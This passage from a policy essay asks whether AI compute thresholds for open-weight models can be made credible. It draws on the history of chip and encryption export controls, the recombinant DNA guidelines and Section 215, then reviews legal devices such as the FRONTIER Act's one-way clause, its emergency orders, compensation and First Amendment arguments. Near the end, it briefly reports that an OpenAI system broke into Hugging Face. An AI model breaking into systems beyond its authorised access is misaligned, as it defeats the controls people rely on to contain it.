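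Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data exchange cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test". A similar version of the newer H100, called the H800, followed in 2023. Both chips were legal to sell and still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, and published the model's weights in December 2024.

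In October 2023 Commerce dropped the data-exchange test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, as did the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, although Commerce gave consumer products like it an easier procedure. The department did not have to give public notice and take comments first, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the law on administrative procedure.

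Six weeks later the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers at a defence conference not to redesign chips around a particular threshold again. If a redesigned chip could still do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Raimondo had been secretary throughout, so no new coalition had taken over. Whether the 2023 rule broke a promise depends on what the promise was. If it was to keep strong AI chips from China while leaving other trade alone, the rule was consistent with it, because the A800 had shown that the data-exchange test was a bad proxy. If the promise was the published test, the rule broke it, because Nvidia had designed products to meet that test and lost them a year later. A developer of open-weight models could end up in the same dispute if it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26, since an official might see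 evasion in what the developer considers compliance. Raimondo's warning goes further than either rule, because in it she treats the attempt to stay below a threshold as a reason to move the threshold.

But Raimondo's threat did not bind anyone either. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the new controls could begin to apply. It went on sale in 2024, and she left office in January 2025 without having restricted it. The Trump administration restricted it that April in a letter to Nvidia, which wrote off about $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In July the same administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences, although the chip had not changed. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets.

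In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The government then loosened controls on chips well beyond the H20. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores almost 16,000, in return for a 25 per cent share. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips scoring up to 21,000 if their memory was not too fast and the buyers met certain conditions. Officials had previously been expected to refuse licences for such chips.

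A threshold that officials raise in exchange for revenue offers little reassurance to safety advocates, or to chip designers, who saw the treatment of one product change twice in about three months. The threshold was a precise number throughout, so everyone could see each change, but the precision did not prevent any of them.

### Encryption from 40 bits to the open internet

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, strongly influenced the licensing decisions. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick export approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Companies could freely sell programs with longer keys at home, and Netscape, for example, offered Americans a version of its web browser with strong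 encryption and everyone else a version with weak encryption.

A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key on the same equipment. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken up to about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

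These demonstrations mattered because anyone could follow them. The limit had stayed the same while computers grew faster, so every year the exportable products protected their buyers less. Failure to update the limit therefore hurt the industry, whereas an outdated compute threshold for AI mostly worries safety advocates.

The government gave way in stages. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control over commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was more sympathetic to exporters. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the keys. Commerce dropped that condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports with keys of any length to most private customers after a single technical review.

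The 2000 rule was even looser for published source code, the human-readable text of a program, which anyone who has it can study, change and run. People could now post encryption source code on the internet without review if they told the government where to find it. Posting it where people in an embargoed country could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it there. Some controls remained, including licence requirements for many sales to foreign governments.

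Software companies pushed hard for the change, arguing that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The companies could also point to a count by researchers at George Washington University, who found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States that year. If a customer in Frankfurt could buy strong encryption from a German firm, an American ban lost American companies a sale without helping the NSA.

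Publication had also weakened the controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, which gave ordinary people strong encryption for email, reached the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then, no verdict could have recalled the copies. The rules had also become hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department decided that a book containing encryption source code could be exported freely but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. People who had written such code sued on free-speech grounds, and one of them won before a federal appeals panel in May 1999, four months before the White House announced the new policy.

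It is hard to say how much each of these pressures contributed, because they all arrived together. The relaxation was not inevitable. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee took the industry's own bill to loosen export controls and approved a version that would have imposed domestic controls for the first time, by requiring encryption sold inside the United States to give the authorities access.

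The attacks of September 2001 were the most telling test of the liberalisation. Two days after them, Senator Judd Gregg called for encryption products to give the government a way in. He abandoned the idea the following month, although the same attacks led to the Patriot Act. Encryption was by then part of every web browser and much of online commerce, and its source code was on servers around the world, so a new restriction would have had many opponents and doubtful effects. The exemption for public source code has lasted through several changes of president, and in 2021 Commerce removed the duty to notify it about most such code.

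Open-weight models share some of these advantages. Nobody can recall them, foreign developers supply good ones, and businesses depend on them. But a foreign encryption product could fully replace an American one, while a foreign open model can replace an American one only for abilities it already has. The government also bore much of the harm from strong encryption, through lost intelligence, and could tolerate it. An official who fears a biological attack may be much less swayed by the fact that other countries are publishing models too.

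### Asilomar and the genetic engineering rules

The rules on recombinant DNA began with scientists restraining themselves. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They feared an altered microbe might escape and spread disease, though nobody then had good evidence about how likely this was.

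About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should come next. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. They also said that scientists should revise the precautions as they learned more. The agreement was therefore openly conditional from the start, and the participants expected the precautions to become stricter or looser.

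The power then passed to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Its guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities like those used for the deadliest germs. They required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments and banned some work, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though private companies could follow them voluntarily.

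Local and federal lawmakers considered further restrictions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the summer of 1976, then allowed them the next year under its own ordinance. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, some of which would have created a federal regulator. Microbiologists and universities organised against the stricter ones, and none of the bills passed.

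Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which failed to establish itself in the intestines of volunteers who swallowed it. Infectious disease specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the more worried scientists and had bred a weakened strain, told the NIH that year that he had changed his mind.

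The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, after public hearings. It lowered the security required for many experiments, exempted others, and replaced the outright bans with case-by-case permission. At the same time, the government added more members from outside science to the committee that advised on the rules. The committee therefore depended less on scientists, which may have made the looser rules easier to accept.

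The best-known experiment came slightly too late to explain that decision. Working in a maximum-security laboratory, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that mice given the live bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations that used a bacterial virus to carry the DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself, and critics argued that the NIH was playing this down. The rules were relaxed further in 1980, after which most work with K-12 needed only the lowest level of security.

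Not everyone accepts that evidence drove the change. The historian Susan Wright has argued that competition and commercial hopes mattered a great deal, and that scientists drew wider conclusions from Falmouth than the discussion there supported. Companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976, did want to move quickly, and the NIH had an interest in seeing the research it funded go ahead. But the critics could read the data and dispute them in scientific journals, and decades of work in thousands of laboratories have not produced the epidemic people feared in 1975.

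Some of the original advocates changed their views faster than the rules changed. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, was soon attacking the guidelines as a waste of effort. A developer who had planned around the signatories' 1974 views would, by 1978, have expected too much caution from several of them. But when some scientists proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, the NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded, and a much-revised version still applies.

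The comparison with open models has an important limit, because the organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. A mouse experiment can show that a bacterium is unlikely to cause an epidemic by itself. But someone who wants to misuse an AI model can try again, combine the model with other tools or retrain it, so a reassuring test is weaker evidence of safety. A laboratory could also destroy its bacteria if a later experiment showed they were dangerous, whereas a developer cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded.

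### What separated the four cases

The four histories differ in several ways that could have affected which way the officials moved.

| Case | Could outsiders check the official reasons? | Shock | Organised users | First major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | No, until the leak of 2013 | The attacks of 2001 | Almost none, since the public did not know | Wider government power, 2006 |
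| Chip exports | They could check the thresholds, but not the intelligence behind them | None, though rivalry with China was growing | Nvidia and other chipmakers | Tighter control, 2023 |
| Encryption exports | Largely yes, through public code-breaking and product surveys | None before the liberalisation | Software firms, banks, civil liberties groups | Looser control, from 1996 |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, through published experiments | None, although there was public alarm | Universities, scientists and, later, companies | Looser control, 1978 |

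These four cases cannot show how often officials tighten thresholds, because they were chosen for being well documented. Many restrictions probably stay unchanged for decades without attracting historians, and a different selection could have produced four tightenings or none. The count of two tightenings in four also depends on the end date. By early 2026 the chip controls were looser in some respects than in 2023, and Section 215 had lapsed.

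Secrecy probably did the most damage in the case of Section 215, where it excluded people who might have objected and kept judges from hearing a second side. But secrecy alone does not explain the outcomes. The NSA's reasons for wanting weak encryption abroad were also largely classified, yet Congress asked the National Research Council to study the policy, and the Council's 1996 report recommended loosening the controls. Thirteen of the sixteen panel members had security clearances, and they judged that the debate could be conducted without classified material. An AI agency could use a similar panel when it cannot publish its tests, though developers would have to trust the panel.

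Organised users did not always win. Nvidia was as well organised as the software companies of the 1990s, but it still lost the right to sell its A800 and H800 chips to China. It did better under a president who was willing to trade access for a share of the revenue. The software companies had a broader case because their customers included American banks and shops that needed to communicate securely with people abroad. The direct beneficiaries of Nvidia's sales were Chinese firms that Washington regarded as rivals. Supporters of open models can point to American businesses that run them, much as the software companies could point to banks. But many of the best open models come from China, so an official who wanted to restrict them could cite the same rivalry.

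The wording of a restriction does not seem to have determined which way it later changed. "Relevant" was vague, and its meaning expanded. The processing score of 4,800 was exact, and Commerce tightened the rule around it. The key-length limit was just as exact, but Commerce raised it until it hardly mattered. The NIH's security levels rested on expert judgement, and the NIH lowered them. Exact numbers did give the people affected notice of a change. Nvidia knew which of its products were restricted on the day each rule was published, while telephone customers waited seven years to learn what "relevant" meant. This supports the earlier suspicion that a capability threshold can move without anyone outside the agency seeing it.

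Relief also came slowly compared with the pace of AI. The NIH took about two and a half years to relax its first guidelines, software exporters waited nearly eight years for the 2000 rule, and bulk collection under Section 215 lasted more than nine years. Moonshot's rivals may release several generations of models in two and a half years. A small developer that loses the right to publish its next model could go out of business before the rule changes, even if the evidence supports it.

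## Can law tie the hands of future regulators?

A safety advocate who wants developers to believe the promise could ask Congress to write it into a statute. AI thresholds in statutes have so far outlasted those in executive measures. But Congress can repeal the statute, so the promise would also need a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents people from breaking a promise or penalizes them if they do.

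### Why a later Congress can repeal the promise

The English jurist William Blackstone stated the basic rule in the 1760s: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." This means Parliament cannot pass a law that a later Parliament cannot repeal. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for an attempt to make a law harder for later legislatures to repeal.

Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the rule for the United States in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a case that also shows its main exception. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres of land to four companies for roughly $500,000, after the buyers had bribed nearly everyone who voted for the sale. Voters removed many of the members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. By then the companies had resold much of the land. Marshall agreed that in general lawmaking one legislature "cannot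 abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". But he held that a later legislature could not undo a completed sale, and the Supreme Court struck down the cancellation, partly because the Constitution forbids states, though not Congress, to impair contracts.

A developer that has already published a model is a little like the people who bought the Georgia land, since no legislature can undo the release or the sale. Permission to publish the next model, however, depends on general legislation. Suppose Congress passed a law in 2027 requiring a two-thirds vote to lower a compute threshold below 10^26 before 2040. The Congress of 2029 could repeal that law, including the two-thirds requirement, by a simple majority.

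American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that courts should abandon the rule against one legislature binding its successors. They found no good basis for it in the Constitution. Congress already commits its successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. They also thought entrenchment could be useful when people will invest only if they trust a policy to last, which is the problem open-model developers face.

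John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority defeat later majorities that voters had elected to change course. Supporters of open models have reason to worry about this too. If Congress had the power to entrench openness, it could use the same power to entrench a ban in the fear that follows an attack, and the ban would be just as hard to remove.

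In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court repeated the old rule that a later Congress may repeal or modify an earlier statute, and added that the later Congress need not use any special wording the earlier one required.

### Making the government pay

Congress can change the law and still owe money for doing so. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose from the 1980s crisis in savings and loan associations, which mainly financed home mortgages. The federal insurance fund could not afford to pay off the depositors of every failed association, so regulators asked healthier institutions to take over some of them. In return, regulators let the buyers count much of the shortfall they took on, which accountants called goodwill, towards the capital they were legally required to hold. Winstar's agreement let it do this for 35 years.

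Congress largely ended the practice in 1989. Several buyers suddenly fell below the capital requirements, and regulators seized two of the three institutions whose cases reached the Supreme Court. The Court ruled seven to two that the government had broken its contracts. Justice David Souter's leading opinion treated the agreements as promises by the government to bear the cost if banking law changed, much as an insurer does, rather than as restrictions on Congress's power to change it.

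In the developer's example, when expected harm is 30, restricting the model gives the public 35 instead of 20, so a payment of more than 15 for breaking the promise removes the incentive to restrict it.

The payment can also be too large. If expected harm is 60, releasing the model would leave the public with −10, so the regulator should restrict it. Fully compensating the developer, whose return would fall from 100 to 20, would cost 80 and leave the public with 35 − 80 = −45. A regulator who counted the payment as a public cost would then allow the release, because −10 is better than −45. Any payment between 15 and 45 leads to the right decision in both cases.

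| Payment if the regulator restricts | Public's result at harm 30 | Public's result at harm 60 | Developer's result if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restrict: 35; allow: 20 | Restrict: 35; allow: −10 | −40 |
| 30 | Restrict: 5; allow: 20 | Restrict: 5; allow: −10 | −10 |
| 40, the developer's unrecovered cost | Restrict: −5; allow: 20 | Restrict: −5; allow: −10 | 0 |
| 80, the developer's lost return | Restrict: −45; allow: 20 | Restrict: −45; allow: −10 | 40 |

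A payment of 40 covers the developer's entire loss, so the developer would have no reason to avoid building a model that will probably prove dangerous. With a payment of 30, the developer still loses 10 if the regulator restricts the model. It will invest only if it sees at least a one-in-five chance of release, which gives it some reason to care about safety.

Real compensation would be much less precise. Glendale Federal, another of the *Winstar* institutions, sued in 1990. A trial judge awarded it about $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court set that award aside, and in 2004 Glendale ended up with about $381 million for its losses from relying on the contract. A small AI laboratory would probably not survive a fourteen-year lawsuit.

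The developer would also need a contract. The buyers in *Winstar* took on failing institutions in exchange for the government's promise. A company that builds open models after hearing a speech has no such agreement. Courts presume that an ordinary statute sets policy and does not create a contract. The Commerce Department also cannot simply sign such agreements itself, because federal law generally bars officials from promising money that Congress has not provided.

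Congress could instead write the payment into a statute. The 2010 Affordable Care Act stated that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of certain losses. Congress later withheld the money, but in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) the Supreme Court held that the government still owed about $12 billion. An AI law could use similar words to promise payment to developers who had trained models in reliance on a published threshold. A later Congress could repeal the offer for future models, but would find it much harder to escape debts already incurred.

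A payment also deters only officials who care about the cost. A permanent Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the United States, so the agency that restricted a model might lose nothing from its own budget. Charging the agency instead would require Congress to act and would make the payment a stronger deterrent, but the agency might then also hesitate to stop a dangerous model.

### The one-way clause in the FRONTIER Act

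The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 restricts the agency directly through a one-way clause, a provision that lets an agency move a threshold in only one direction. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, "increase" the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but gives no power to decrease it.

Section 3(f) also comes close to putting the promise into law. The official must choose the thresholds that best cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, accounting for more efficient algorithms and hardware. But the official can only raise the thresholds, so they can exempt a harmless model above 10^26 and cannot bring in a dangerous one below it. At least every two years, the official must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

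In the earlier example of agency drift, the agency cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.2 and the House blocked any attempt to restore it. Under section 3(f), a court could strike down that cut as beyond the agency's powers, so developers would not need a vote in Congress. The agency could still raise the threshold to 10^26.4 with the president's support, so the clause stops the drift that supporters of open models fear but not the drift that safety advocates fear. Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, though he saw some flaws.

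It is less clear whether an official could reverse an earlier increase. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 in 2028, a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, and a new Under Secretary wants to return the threshold to 10^26 in 2030. The developer could argue that the Under Secretary has no power to lower a threshold. The Under Secretary could reply that agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, and that repealing this one only restores the number Congress chose. A cautious developer would rely on 10^26 and treat any higher threshold as temporary.

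The clause does not control what happens to models above the 10^26 compute threshold. The Under Secretary still writes the criteria for when publishing weights counts as a "substantial modification". If it counts, the developer must publish a report with the results of any such assessment before or when it releases the weights. The Under Secretary can also order a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to obtain an extra assessment. These duties don't amount to a ban, but the Under Secretary can make the criteria stricter without changing the compute threshold.

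The bill may also create a problem for small companies, because it adds together the computation used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning (additional training that adapts a model to a particular use). Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it with a tiny amount of extra computation. On one reading, the start-up has now trained a model above the threshold and must publish its own report. A court might reject that reading because the start-up did not perform the original training, but the text permits it.

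Congress can amend the clause, and members wanted changes to the bill almost immediately. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted new language on containing models after an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face. A separate bill introduced the same day as the FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Congress could weaken the one-way clause without amending it, by giving another department a power of this kind.

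It is unclear whether Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the clause. Hashim and colleagues do not mention it in their account of the revision, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would therefore have given developers some protection from stricter states as well as from the Under Secretary, but the protection from states was dropped within five months. Any version that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues note Democrats will control.

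### Emergency orders above the threshold

The July bill's emergency power could affect open models more than any change the Under Secretary makes to the threshold. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every developer of a model above 10^26, so the revenue and spending tests that exempt small companies from other duties would not exempt them from this power.

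The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" risk of this kind. A Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as a capable model exists, even if nobody expects an attack for years. A developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless, and a court might agree.

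An order would go through several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing within the department. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
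3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must first issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that moment.

These deadlines put pressure on the government. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. The Secretary cannot start again with another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

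Even so, one provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days. Three renewals would extend this to 405 days, by which time rivals might have released several newer models. Ninety-day renewals are also a weak safeguard if reviewers keep accepting the same justification. Judges reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records about every 90 days, and the programme continued for years.

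Until the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could challenge the provisional one in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. One federal court in Washington would hear any challenge to the final order quickly, but could overturn it only if the Secretary had acted unlawfully or unreasonably. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

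An order would do little about weights a developer had already published. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but not someone who had downloaded the model independently. The power is therefore most useful just before publication, when the Secretary has to act on a forecast of harm.

Section 8 also protects developers by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the developer could sue. The panic ban that Scott Alexander fears would have to go through section 8's written findings, deadlines and hearings, unless Congress passed it.

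Officials could get around this protection by giving another reason for a restriction. The proposals to restrict Chinese open models in 2026 had more to do with distillation and rivalry than with an imminent catastrophe. Officials could also use export controls. The bill also provides that no other law authorises such an emergency restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. Under *Dorsey*, a later Congress could ignore that requirement if its intention was clear.

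### Expiry dates and notice periods

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which changes who gains from deadlock. In the example of agency drift, the House could keep the stricter threshold by blocking every bill. If the whole law were about to expire, the Senate and the president could refuse to renew it unless the House accepted 10^26 again. The House would probably agree, because otherwise there would be no threshold.

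Safety advocates have good reason to dislike that bargain. The side that minds an expiry least can demand the most in negotiations, and if those fail, restrictions on truly dangerous models end along with the rest. Section 215 lapsed similarly in 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a text.

Legislatures can remove expiry dates. When Congress renewed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2006, it made 14 of 16 temporary provisions permanent. An expiry date on a protection for developers is even less reassuring. The June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill, which the Future of Privacy Forum compared with state laws, would have restricted state rules for only three years, so a developer planning a longer project could not have known what rules would follow.

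A notice period is more modest, because it gives people time to adjust to a change without preventing it. Most new federal regulations take effect at least 30 days after publication, though an agency can shorten this for good cause. The FRONTIER Act would require 180 days' notice before a change to its thresholds. But the agency could raise those thresholds, not lower them, so a developer just above the old threshold would have to wait six more months to escape its duties. The bill sets no comparable delay for stricter criteria on the release of weights.

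A more useful notice period would match the time it takes to plan and train a model. Congress could provide, for example, that a lower threshold applies only to models whose training begins at least a year after the agency announces it. In the developer's example, this would protect the 60 already spent, and the developer could invest even if it expected the rules to tighten later. But it would also protect a model whose expected harm rose from 30 to 60 during training, so Congress would almost certainly add an exception for emergencies. The developer would then need to know how easily officials could declare an emergency.

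### What judges can and cannot hold steady

Judges can enforce a statutory threshold against an agency that exceeds its powers. The Supreme Court strengthened their role in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

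*Loper Bright* should make some reinterpretations harder. Under *Chevron*, the two agency heads who disagreed about whether a model gave laboratory beginners "real help" might both have won in court, and a later head could have switched back. Now a court would choose the best reading, and later officials would normally have to follow it. Developers could plan around that reading, though they might wait years for a court to rule.

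Congress can, however, return much of the discretion to agencies. Under *Loper Bright*, it can let an agency define a term or fill in details within the limits of the law. The FRONTIER Act does this by directing the Under Secretary to write the criteria for a substantial modification. A judge would check whether the criteria were lawful and reasoned, but could not replace them just because other criteria would be better.

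Even after *Loper Bright*, if the agency and the developer disagree about what a test of a model's biological weapons risk showed, the court will usually ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself sensibly. A court could rule that the law requires a 10 per cent improvement in the beginners' results and still accept the agency's disputed finding that a model improves them by 12 per cent.

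Some restrictions largely escape this kind of review. The main export-control statute exempts decisions under it from the usual provisions for challenging agency action in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. Informal pressure is also difficult to challenge, because a developer cannot easily prove that officials have departed from a standard it has never seen. The administration has not published its testing framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) lists what the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

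Judges also change their minds, as the Supreme Court did when it overruled *Chevron*, and their rulings may favour either side. A court could read "catastrophic risk" more broadly than any agency had, as judges once read the Clean Air Act to require more than Congress seems to have expected. Supporters of open models would then be asking Congress to override a court instead of an agency.

### An antitrust deal for open weights

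A safe harbor in a law shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, uses one to get more American open-weight models released. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the proposal would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

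Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers turn to Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular. A company cannot plan a product around an American model that may never appear. A release schedule would help, and it would give the leading laboratories a legal reason to keep releasing weights, though some might prefer to publish nothing.

But the proposal commits the laboratories, not the regulators. Officials could still restrict open models in general, and Congress could later withdraw the antitrust protection. The risk evaluation condition also brings back the original problem, because someone has to decide what counts as passing. If the evaluators became stricter, the schedule would slip without any change in the law, and a laboratory that made more money from closed models might not object.

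The deal has one advantage over a bare promise, because each side gives something up, as the government and the buyers did in *Winstar*. Congress could authorise individual contracts in which a laboratory agrees to publish models on schedule and the government agrees to pay compensation if it later blocks a model that had passed. That would go well beyond the proposal, and it would directly protect only the laboratories that signed, so a small developer outside the deal would have no contract to enforce.

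### Are model weights speech?

If the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covered the publication of weights, developers would have a protection that no Congress or agency could repeal. The legal argument comes from the fight over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, holding that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published.

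Developers cannot rely on that ruling as precedent. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. Even the original panel had limited its reasoning to source code and declined to treat all software as expressive.

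*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The ruling still stands and binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

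Under *Junger*, the government could still regulate what code does if it had a substantial interest, showed that the harm was real rather than conjectural, and restricted no more speech than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. In 2025, in a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the view that all code is automatically speech.

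Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers can read source code that another person wrote, but weights are produced by a training process, and nobody can read through trillions of numbers and understand the ideas in them. Supporters of open models can reply that researchers publish weights to share their results, and that other researchers study them to learn how a model works. A digital music file also carries speech, even though nobody can read it. No Supreme Court decision settles whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the question unclear, and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

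Such protections could restrain regulators even if weights are not speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act falls short of this. The Secretary must justify a provisional order at a hearing within the Commerce Department, but the developer must then start the court case. If a court decided that weights were speech, a developer would have a strong argument that this procedure was inadequate.

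The government might still win in an extreme case. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though the article was plainly speech. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A judge who believed a model would help someone start an epidemic could make a similar exception for its weights.

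Foreign developers are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad, which the Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about communist propaganda in the mail. An American business wanting to download a Chinese model could try to use that right, but it would first have to persuade a court that the weights were speech.

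### Treaties

Other governments would also object if the United States broke a promise it had made in a treaty. But in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as Donald Trump did with the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The United States may still have obligations to other countries after Congress passes a conflicting law, but an American developer usually cannot enforce them.

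Investment treaties come closer to providing compensation. Germany extended the working lives of its nuclear plants in 2010, then reversed the decision the next year after the Fukushima disaster. In 2021 it agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion. One of them, the Swedish company Vattenfall, had brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors and continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. A similar treaty for AI could make a government pay foreign developers for breaking a promise about open-weight models. However, it would not normally protect a country's own companies, and governments would probably insist on an exception for national security.

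### The legal devices compared

| Device | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched statute | Agencies, while it remains in force | Any later Congress, by a simple majority | Courts will not enforce the limit on repeal |
| Compensation by contract or statute | The government, as a debtor | Congress, for future models | Officials can still restrict a model, and payment may take years |
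| One-way clause | The Under Secretary | Congress | Officials can tighten the duties above the threshold |
| Emergency orders as the only route | Federal officials, including the president | Congress | Officials can restrict a model for a different reason |
| Sunset clause | Congress, which must vote or let the law expire | Congress, by renewing the law or removing the date | Renewal can become routine, and expiry also ends useful restrictions |
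| Notice period | The agency | Congress, or the agency in an emergency | It delays a restriction without preventing it |
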